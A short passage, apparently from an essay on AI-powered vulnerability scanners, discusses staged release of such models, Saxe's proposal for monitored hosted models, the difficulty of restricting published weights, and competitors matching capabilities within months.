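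The experience of radare2 supports part of this argument. Its maintainer had fixed everything OpenAI's equivalent programme found, and Anthropic's scanner still found 372 more flaws once small projects could use it. But having more defenders helps less if most of them can't fix flaws quickly. Saxe's proposal for hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, would also work as a late stage of a staged release. His call for American companies to publish more model weights is harder to reconcile with staging, because nobody can restrict access to weights once they are published.

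Staging a release delays the spread of a dangerous ability only until another developer releases a similar model, as Z.ai did about four months after Anthropic began sharing Mythos with defenders.
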